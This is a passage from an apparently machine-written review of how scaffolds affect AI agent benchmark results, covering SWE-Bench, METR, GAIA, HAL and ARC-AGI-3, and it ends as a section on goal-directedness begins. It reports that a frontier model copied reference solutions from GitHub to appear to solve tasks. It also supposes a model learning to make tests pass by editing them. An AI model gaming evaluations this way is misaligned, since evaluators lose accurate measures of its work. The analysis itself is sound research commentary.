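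It was still unreliable on harder problems, solving only 23.6% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that reasoning models were better at proposing plans but still needed a verifier.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools or feedback, and VAL checked only their final plans. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had 30 minutes for each problem. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360, first with ordinary names for objects and actions and then with random strings in place of those names.

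| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini sometimes recognised a familiar type of puzzle despite the random names, so its training may have helped. But in the four types it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were random. Some of the models' valid plans had several hundred steps. These results are very hard to explain as retrieval of similar plans, and they refute the general claim that a language model cannot plan without a verifier. They fit Kambhampati's point that a fixed amount of computation per token is too little for careful reasoning, since these models write long chains of thought before they answer.

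His recommendation to use a verifier holds up better. Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and its answers came with no guarantee of being correct. A classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing, while a language model may return a plausible plan that doesn't work. The planners typically needed only seconds on a single processor core, whereas the models needed large clusters of specialised chips. Classical planners are still clearly better when a task requires the shortest possible plan.

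In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Brooker argues that what a model can do with other software matters more than what it can do alone. For instance, a model can write one line of code that counts the letters in a word, at about a millionth of the cost of having a better model count them directly. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells a product built on the same principle. A language model translates a company's documents into formal rules, and a logical solver checks whether an AI system's answers are consistent with them. If the model mistranslates a refund policy, the solver will approve answers that violate the actual policy.

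## Controlled comparisons of scaffolds around the same model

Researchers who introduce a scaffold usually test it against a plain prompt or an older method. Such tests can show that the new scaffold helps, but measuring how much a finished agent's score depends on its scaffold requires giving one model the same tasks in two or more complete scaffolds. In these comparisons, the difference in scores ranges from almost zero to more than 30 percentage points.

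### What changing only the scaffold can show

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 642 programming tasks in several scaffolds. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a terminal and stops any command after 30 seconds. Another, Pi, adds tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent and 96.6% with Pi. It solved 15 tasks only with mini-SWE-agent and 21 only with Pi. If each scaffold were equally likely to be the successful one on each of those 36 tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about 41% of the time, so the result is no evidence that Pi is better.

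Even a clear difference between scaffolds can have several causes. A scaffold that calls the model more often uses more tokens, and the extra computation may help more than the design does. A scaffold built for one benchmark may suit only that benchmark. The model may also have been trained with one of the scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed results from a public leaderboard, point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude. Any benefit would then come from the combination, and a comparison that changes only the scaffold could not show how much each contributed.

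Some score differences between scaffolds have nothing to do with their design. While revising their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, so a scaffold with internet access could score higher by letting the model look up the answers. In their later comparison, 13 runs failed because two scaffolds supplied a version of Node (a program for running JavaScript) that differed from the grader's.

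A scaffold can also do the work that a test is meant to measure, which hides differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and removes duplicates. The scaffold retried failed downloads, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script that used no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the researchers left the scaffold's decisions to the model and compared its records with the true ones, eight models that had scored almost the same ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

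### Small gaps between general-purpose scaffolds

In February 2026, METR tested whether its time horizon estimates were too low because it used its own scaffolds instead of commercial ones. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in the simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in the more elaborate Triframe. To allow for chance, it recalculated the horizons on many bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the results with repeats allowed. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe appeared to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

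Time horizon estimates are uncertain enough that this test could miss a moderate difference. Each commercial product was probably compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model, since preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 performed better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain the tie, because raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

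Training a model for a particular scaffold may still affect the results for Codex. METR used the ordinary GPT-5, not GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in that scaffold. METR doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would still matter. The test also had no human user, though these products are built for one, and GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering further help.

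Dan and colleagues compared three models in three scaffolds. OpenCode, like Pi, gives the model separate tools for working with files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the scaffold made almost no difference to accuracy, though their scores were so high that there was little room for one. Inkling did clearly worse with Pi. The scaffold sometimes had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million with all three scaffolds.

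In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 terminal tasks. For the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task differed much more, by a factor of up to 40.

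The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was the same for both models. Most failures with Goose came from faulty reasoning. Most with OpenHands-SDK came from checking the work or reaching the turn limit, and most with OpenCode came from idling until time ran out. Two scaffolds with similar scores may therefore need different fixes.

### How a three-point gap becomes 0.3% of the variance

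Dan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in their results came from each source. Each result was the success or failure of a single attempt.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Particular pairing of model and scaffold | 0.36% |
| Everything else, including chance differences between runs | 65.0% |

The 0.29% share in this table understates how much scaffolds matter. Averaged over the three models, OpenCode solved 95.2% of the tasks and Pi 92.2%, and that three-point gap accounts for most of the 0.29%. The share is tiny because single results vary so much, from complete failure to complete success. If one scaffold solved 50% of tasks and another 60%, the choice between them would still explain only 1% of the variance in single attempts.

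The choice of model also explains only a small share of the variance, even though Kimi K3 beat Inkling by almost nine points on average. The variance split can therefore be used to compare the effects of models and scaffolds on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that neither matters.

Researchers get much larger effects when they calculate the variance of average scores instead of single attempts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* for three models on 100 programming tasks, running each combination twice.

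| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance is 18.5 squared percentage points across a row, where only the scaffold changes, and 2.4 down a column, where only the model changes. Changing the scaffold thus produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. The same calculation on Dan and colleagues' scores gives 3.7 for scaffolds and 16.8 for models, so changing the model produced about 4.5 times as much variance there.

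The choice of models and scaffolds explains most of this reversal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and deliberately used unequal scaffolds. The minimal scaffold could not retry after an error, compress a long history or check its work, while the full one could do all three and also return to an earlier state. Dan and colleagues compared three scaffolds that were working products, and one of their models, Inkling, was clearly weaker than the others. Without Inkling, the variance would be about 0.4 for scaffolds and 0.5 for models.

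Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and do not present the ratio as universal. Their experiment is good evidence that retries and checks can add 8 to 13 points to a current model's score. It is much weaker evidence that changing the scaffold changes how models rank. They counted six such reversals in nine comparisons, but the models were never more than five points apart, or 10 runs out of 200.

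### The GAIA experiment

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest gap in a preregistered comparison, meaning one where the predictions and method were published before the data were collected. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require searching the web, reading files or running code. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question with five models.

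The scaffolds were ReAct and two that separate planning from action. In one, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. In the other, the model acts in turn as a planner that divides up the task, an actor that does each part and a rater that reviews progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

That 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, which mostly affected Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Excluding them seems fairer, but it could overstate the scaffolds' performance if the defect occurred more often on difficult questions.

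ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the gap may partly reflect a better way of finding information. Comparing those two is cleaner because they had the same tools. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% when it planned once and then acted, and 75.2% with the three roles. For GPT-5.5, all three scaffolds were within 6 points of each other.

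Starace had planned to let the models use their built-in reasoning but switched it off to control costs. This may have enlarged the effect, since a scaffold that makes a model write a plan could replace some of the reasoning the model would otherwise have done unprompted. More computation probably doesn't explain the effect, because on the harder questions ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 for the three-role scaffold and 6 for the plan-first one, and also produced the most output.

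### Scaffolds from a model's own maker

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared its own scaffold with development kits from Anthropic and OpenAI on 10 long scenarios, with tasks such as building a game. Each score is the percentage of requirements that the agent met.

| Model | Benchmark's own scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
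| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Li and colleagues describe a "home-field advantage", but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from Opus. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit, while GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, which come from other companies, gained 10.6 and 8.6 points in Anthropic's kit. Their makers may have trained them for Anthropic's kit, as the paper suggests, or the kit may have better instructions. The comparison used only 10 scenarios, so a change from zero to full marks on two of them would account for nearly all of Opus's gain.

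METR found no such advantage for the same model in Claude Code, but its tasks and feedback were different. In *AgencyBench*, a second model played the user, told the agent which requirements it had missed and let it try again. METR's agents worked without any human input, while people who use Claude Code often check on its progress. Anthropic's scaffold may therefore help more when the agent gets feedback than when it works alone, though neither study tested this directly.

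### Specialist scaffolds and the cost of a result

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) shows some of the largest gaps between scaffolds. It runs many models on several benchmarks, usually with both a general scaffold and one made for the benchmark. In the general scaffold, the model takes every action, including web searches, by writing Python code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that on 50 programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, and 34% with HAL's general scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% with SWE-agent and 12% with the general scaffold.

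These gaps are much wider than those between mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode, which are all designed for programming. A developer can gain a lot by replacing an unsuitable scaffold, but may gain almost nothing by swapping one good programming scaffold for another.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the specialist scaffolds on HAL improved accuracy, though some used many more tokens. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, the specialist scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The researchers warn that specialist scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work as well elsewhere.

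They estimate that, in the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold reaches the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They also estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year as models improve, so this saving would equal two years of progress. But they compare the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy with each scaffold, which may involve different models, so the estimate doesn't show that changing the scaffold usually makes the same model 100 times cheaper to run.

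Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They first accounted for the benchmark and the cost of each run, which together explained about 52% of the variance, then compared how much adding either the scaffold or the model raised that figure. This method is reasonable for studying value for money, but it favours scaffolds in a comparison of ability. Stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for cost removes part of the difference between strong and weak models.

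Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed HAL results without that adjustment. They could not tell whether models or scaffolds made the larger overall difference, and put the odds at about even. They estimated an 84% probability that which tasks an agent solves depends more on its scaffold than on its model. Two scaffolds can have the same average score but solve different tasks.

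### Whether the best model stays the best

A scaffold that adds 10 points to every model changes all the scores but not the order. The order changes only when a scaffold suits some models better than others. Hardy and colleagues measure this with inter-scaffold reliability, which in simplified form is:

reliability = variance between models that both scaffolds show / (that variance + variance specific to one scaffold)

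A value of 1 means two scaffolds rank the models identically, and a value near 0 means the rankings are almost unrelated. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, where they complete tasks on websites. The uncertainty is large because most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% intervals are 0.63 to 0.95 for CORE-Bench Hard and almost 0 to 0.58 for Online-Mind2Web.

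Gundlach and colleagues saw clear differences between scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, with costs sometimes differing a hundredfold. The two findings are compatible because a better scaffold can help nearly every model without changing their order much. On Online-Mind2Web, someone choosing a model would need to test it in the scaffold they plan to use.

Rankings of complete agents were very reliable on all nine HAL benchmarks, with values from 0.94 to 0.99 on a similar scale, while the values for rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard is therefore much more reliable for a company choosing a finished agent than for a researcher trying to identify the best model.

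Adding tasks does little to fix this. Suppose the lasting differences between models have a variance of 1, and the extra differences that appear only in a particular scaffold also have a variance of 1. With two scaffolds and unlimited tasks, the reliability of the model ranking cannot exceed

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67

With ten scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.91. Each scaffold suits some models better than others. Adding tasks measures these differences more precisely, but averaging them out requires more scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

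Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. The choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it also changed the models' ranking.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If training teaches models to do what scaffolds do, the gaps between scaffolds should shrink as models improve. Figures that Guo and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, seem to show this narrowing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

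Much of that contrast depends on one old result, the 33.6% entry. It is labelled June 2024, while most entries that specify a version use the October 2024 release of the model. Without that entry, the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points, compared with 4.4 for Opus.

The Opus range has problems too. Its lowest score belongs to Opus 4 and its two higher ones to Opus 4.5, so part of the spread comes from a better model. It also covers three scaffolds, compared with six for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and including more scaffolds usually widens the range. Different teams ran these tests with different settings for reasoning and retries. Guo and colleagues warn that the figures do not come from a controlled experiment.

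A somewhat better comparison uses the same two scaffolds with several models. SWE-agent with extra tools gives the model commands for editing files, while mini-SWE-agent is a reduced version of about 100 lines of code.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gap | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points | 21% |
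| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 points | 17% |

The gap in points falls by almost half, but stronger models also fail less often, so a scaffold has fewer failures to prevent. As a share of those failures, the benefit of the fuller scaffold falls only from 22% to 17%, and differences in settings could easily explain that drop. The figures are consistent with either a slow decline in the value of scaffolding or no decline.

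Starace tested the idea more directly by predicting that stronger models would show smaller gaps. The prediction held for the three Claude models on the easier GAIA questions, but not on the harder ones:

| Model, weakest first | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

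These figures again leave out the runs that the software defect spoiled, and the difference in tools probably contributes to the gaps. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a strong model can answer an easy question in almost any scaffold, and on a harder one it may be able to use help that a weaker model couldn't. If so, scaffolds will stop mattering for each kind of task as models master it, but will still matter for tasks that remain difficult.

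Results from other benchmarks are mixed. On the 51 hardest tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the number of tasks solved varied between scaffolds by one for GLM-5.3, four for Kimi K3 and 11 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. This suggests that better models depend less on the scaffold, and the stronger two still had several tasks left to solve. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, Guo and colleagues list scores from 64.7% to 78.4% for GPT-5.3 Codex, a much stronger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lowest-scoring scaffold ran out of time in 21% of its attempts and the highest-scoring in 12%, which may explain part of that gap.

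Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that better models will not remove the need for scaffolds, because a model can recover from an error only if the scaffold reports it. They also note that as models improved, companies redesigned their scaffolds rather than abandoning them. In one project they cite, an automated search for a better scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, although such a search may also tune the scaffold to the benchmark.

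Their argument is weaker when applied to checking the work. mini-SWE-agent has no separate component for this, but a model can run tests in the scaffold's terminal at any point. Dan and colleagues found that runs in which the model tested its work after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, even within the same scaffold, and this held for all three models. This is a correlation, though, and a model may test more often when a task is already going well.

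## One model, two kinds of memory: the ARC-AGI-3 results

Scaffolds usually differ in several ways at once, such as tools, instructions and time limits, so it is hard to tell which difference raised a score. Tests on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar games, come closer to isolating the effect of one difference. The model and the games stayed the same, and the scaffolds differed mainly in how much of the model's earlier work it could still read.

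### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the benchmark's games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, then sees the new grid. Models receive the grid as text. The games rely on ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. They contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

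The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The model has to find out the rules and what counts as winning by playing. ARC Prize intends this to test exploration (choosing actions that reveal something), modelling (working out rules that predict what actions do), goal-setting (deciding what state of the game to aim for), and planning and execution (reaching that state, and changing course when a plan fails).

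For each level the agent completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline, roughly the median for first-time players who completed the level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the baseline and limits the credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. Later levels carry more weight. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so an agent can reason for any length of time.

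Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the launch in March 2026, scored 0.5%. An agent that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4%, so the models failed most levels rather than just playing them slowly.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. But OpenAI later estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

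### What GPT-5.6 Sol could remember between moves

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and keeps 110 private. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set. The private games are harder than the public ones and share few rules with them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before Astra, scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold and reports results from an alternative scaffold on the public games.

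| | Official scaffold, July 2026 | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Grids, moves and short visible notes | The oldest drop out once the history passes 175,000 characters | A summary replaces the history once it passes 175,000 tokens |
| Private reasoning | Disappears after every action | Stays in the history until the summary replaces it |

The two limits are nearly equal because most of the text is grids, which take up about one token per character in OpenAI's models. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the official scaffold could give the model at most about 42 past grids.

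Suppose the model presses a key and a door opens on the far side of the grid. In its private reasoning, it considers three explanations, rejects two and plans a test of the third. It then replies with its next action and a few words. On the following turn, the official scaffold shows it the action and those few words, but not that reasoning, so it has to work out the game again from the record of moves. Once the grid where the door opened drops out of the history, the model may have no record that the key did anything. With retained reasoning, it can carry on with its test, and compaction may preserve the discovery after the original grid is gone.

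Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official scaffold and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. It produced a sixth as many output tokens in the second setup, so extra computation cannot explain the gain. OpenAI found that the model needed less reasoning for each move because it could continue from its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI tested its own model, compared results on the easier public games, and gave no separate score for each setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. But Opus's score comes from ARC Prize's official test, so the comparison does not show which model was better.

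### Why ARC Prize allowed the settings

ARC Prize had excluded special scaffolds from its official scores because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the software around it. With a scaffold from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that such scaffolds do not carry over to new games. But neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the scaffold did carry over to one new game.

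The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI by ruling out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every user of a company's models can switch on. He acknowledged that companies might then compete under different conditions, and thought this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

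By September, ARC Prize was reporting scores under both the Standard harness, where the model has only its own notes, and the Provider Adapter harness. The adapter uses the context management that the model's maker designed, which for OpenAI means the same two settings.

### Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both conditions on the semi-private games. Users can set how much private reasoning the model does, from "none" to "max".

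| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% on the "none" setting, 34 points more than on "max" without it. For these games, keeping earlier work available mattered much more than doing more reasoning about each move. Runs with the adapter were also cheaper at every setting, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,500 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

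As reasoning increases from "low" to "max", the gap between the two conditions shrinks from 80.5 points to 35.9. More reasoning seems to make up for some of the lost memory, perhaps because a model that thinks for longer can reconstruct more of its earlier work. Such a model can also write better notes. Astra recorded games in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction it faces.

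The "none" row is an exception to the pattern. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as it did on "low". ARC Prize does not explain this. Without private reasoning, a model may do more of its working in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. On "low", some of that working would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. Comparing the length and content of the visible replies at the two settings could test this explanation.

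If Astra does no private reasoning on "none", it should have little reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points in the same row. Much of that gain may come from compaction, or Astra may keep useful information in a form that "none" does not switch off. ARC Prize cannot read what the adapter preserves, which it calls an "opaque reasoning state". Testing retained reasoning and compaction separately would help to distinguish these explanations, but ARC Prize reported results only for the two combined.

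The adapter's scores are also weak evidence about how much reasoning helps once the model has its memory, because they are so close to the maximum. On harder games, the difference between "none" and "max" might be large in that condition too.

### Missing part or withheld memory

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the gap as evidence that the scaffold accounts for much of the score. On this reading, OpenAI sells a model, but it was an assembled system that scored 99.9%. A program has to save the earlier reasoning and put it back into the context window, so anyone who counts only the network as the language model can fairly say that the model needed this program to solve nearly all the games.

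But the adapter adds very little of its own and mostly gives the model back its earlier work. It supplies no goals, plans or knowledge of the games, and it doesn't check whether a proposed move is sensible. In both conditions, the model has to explore the game, infer the rules, decide what to aim for and choose every action. The adapter is very different from MAKER, whose designers split a puzzle into single moves and used voting to choose each one.

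Letting the model keep its earlier reasoning is also closer to the conditions in which people played. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. A person who had to rely on only a few of their own notes before each action would probably do much worse too. OpenAI also says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so the official scaffold put Sol in a situation it was not trained for.

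The stronger case for the Standard harness concerns longer work. On a job lasting months, every system will have to choose what to keep, because no context window holds everything. Astra's drop from 99.9% to 62.7% suggests it does not yet choose well enough. But the games are short. People's successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, so even the adapter's success is not evidence that a model can accumulate experience over months, which is the gap Hassabis describes.

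The results fit the withheld-memory reading better. They support the claim that a model needs access to its past work in some form, and that its own notes are currently a poor substitute for the rest of that work. They are not evidence for the broader claim that engineers must add a separate planner or symbolic rules before a language model can learn a new game.

The model still made a large difference under fixed conditions. On the official test without the adapter, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to the 30.2% reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) in July, then to Astra's 62.7% in September. TNW points out that many reports of Astra's launch, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two models ran in different harnesses. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached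 only 38.3%, and that was on easier games.

Better general ability may not explain all of the rise. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's sudden gain and suggested that targeted training data and reinforcement learning could have contributed. ARC Prize can refuse to use a custom scaffold, but it can't easily tell whether a company has trained a model on thousands of similar games. It had suspected something similar with its earlier benchmarks, when Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without being told it.

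### When Astra could write its own tools

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a sandbox where the model could execute code. For each game, Astra wrote programs to read the board, predict the effects of actions and search for a plan. In one maze game, it started with `maze_solver.py`, added `combat_solver.py` when it met guards and wrote `patrol_solver.py` for guards that moved. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared its predictions with what happened.

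This adds more than the adapter does. A search program can try thousands of move sequences exactly, without running the network for each one, and can store its results outside the context window. Marcus would call the result neurosymbolic, with some justification, because explicit rules did part of the reasoning about the game. But Astra discovered the rules and wrote the programs, whereas Cyc's engineers had to write its rules by hand. ARC Prize gave no score for PRO-LONG, so the test shows how Astra used the tools but not how much they helped.

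Other developers report scores of up to 100% on the public games for their own scaffolds, which run code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists these results, all from before Astra's release. Opus 5 reportedly solved every level using Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, with little more than a loop, file tools and the ability to run scripts. The public games are easier, and anyone can study them while designing a scaffold, so these results are weaker evidence about new games than Astra's results are. They still suggest that a model can work around limited memory by searching a saved log, without access to its earlier reasoning.

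ARC Prize expects the most general of these ideas to move into the models or the services companies provide around them. *ARC-AGI-3* cites the precedent of chain-of-thought, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Retained reasoning and compaction have already partly made this move, because developers can switch them on without writing their own scaffold.

### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

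On "max" with the adapter, Astra did better than people by the benchmark's own measure, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood a game. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could complete the games.

Astra's weaker result, 62.7% in the Standard harness, is still above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average human tester, even though Astra played the harder games.

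The measure doesn't include cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses. The difference would matter to an employer, but it doesn't count against Astra under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which concerns how much experience a system needs to learn something.

When the benchmark came out, Chollet said that rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize regards Astra as a major advance. But it had warned at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and after Astra's result its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports.

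The reason is that the games are narrow. They all have fixed rules, definite goals, the same kind of grid and a small set of controls. A person starting a business, by contrast, has to cope with customers who change their minds and may never find out whether a different decision would have worked better.

In September, ARC Prize was still exploring what its next benchmark should measure. It named two candidates, recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and open-ended innovation. Innovation would be especially hard to score with the present method, because an invention has no fixed winning condition and no standard number of steps that a person would need.

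## Experiments on whether agents pursue goals

To win an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model has to work out what counts as winning and keep trying to achieve it. Some critics think this only looks like pursuing a goal. Pretraining teaches a network to predict how a text continues. A network that can predict the moves of a chess player desperate to win can predict those of a player bribed to lose just as well. On this view, the characters in the text, including a chatbot's helpful assistant, have goals, but the network does not.

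If the critics are right, a generally intelligent system needs something besides the model to supply its goals. The scaffold already partly does this by repeating the task in every prompt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) accept a version of the critics' argument. An optimiser is a system that reliably chooses whatever brings about some outcome. They hold that a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning, and that turning it into one takes considerable effort.

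The usual reply is that developers now make that effort. Reinforcement learning rewards results instead of imitation, so it favours any behaviour that leads to success, including trying a second method when the first fails. A system that does this across many situations behaves as though it had an aim.

However, the reward does not determine which aim the model learns. A model rewarded when its code passes tests might learn to write working programs or to make tests pass by any means, and its behaviour would look the same until it could edit a test. Comparing the model to an actor playing a character also matters less once the character has a terminal and an email account, because the emails it sends are real. Most experimenters therefore measure how strongly a system's behaviour favours a particular outcome, without trying to determine whose goal it is.

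### Separating effort from ability

A student who scores 60% in an exam may be lazy or may know only 60% of the material. Success rates for agents have the same ambiguity. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove it by testing a model on the parts of a task, predicting how well it could do the whole, and then checking how far it fell short:

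goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result predicted from abilities − random result)

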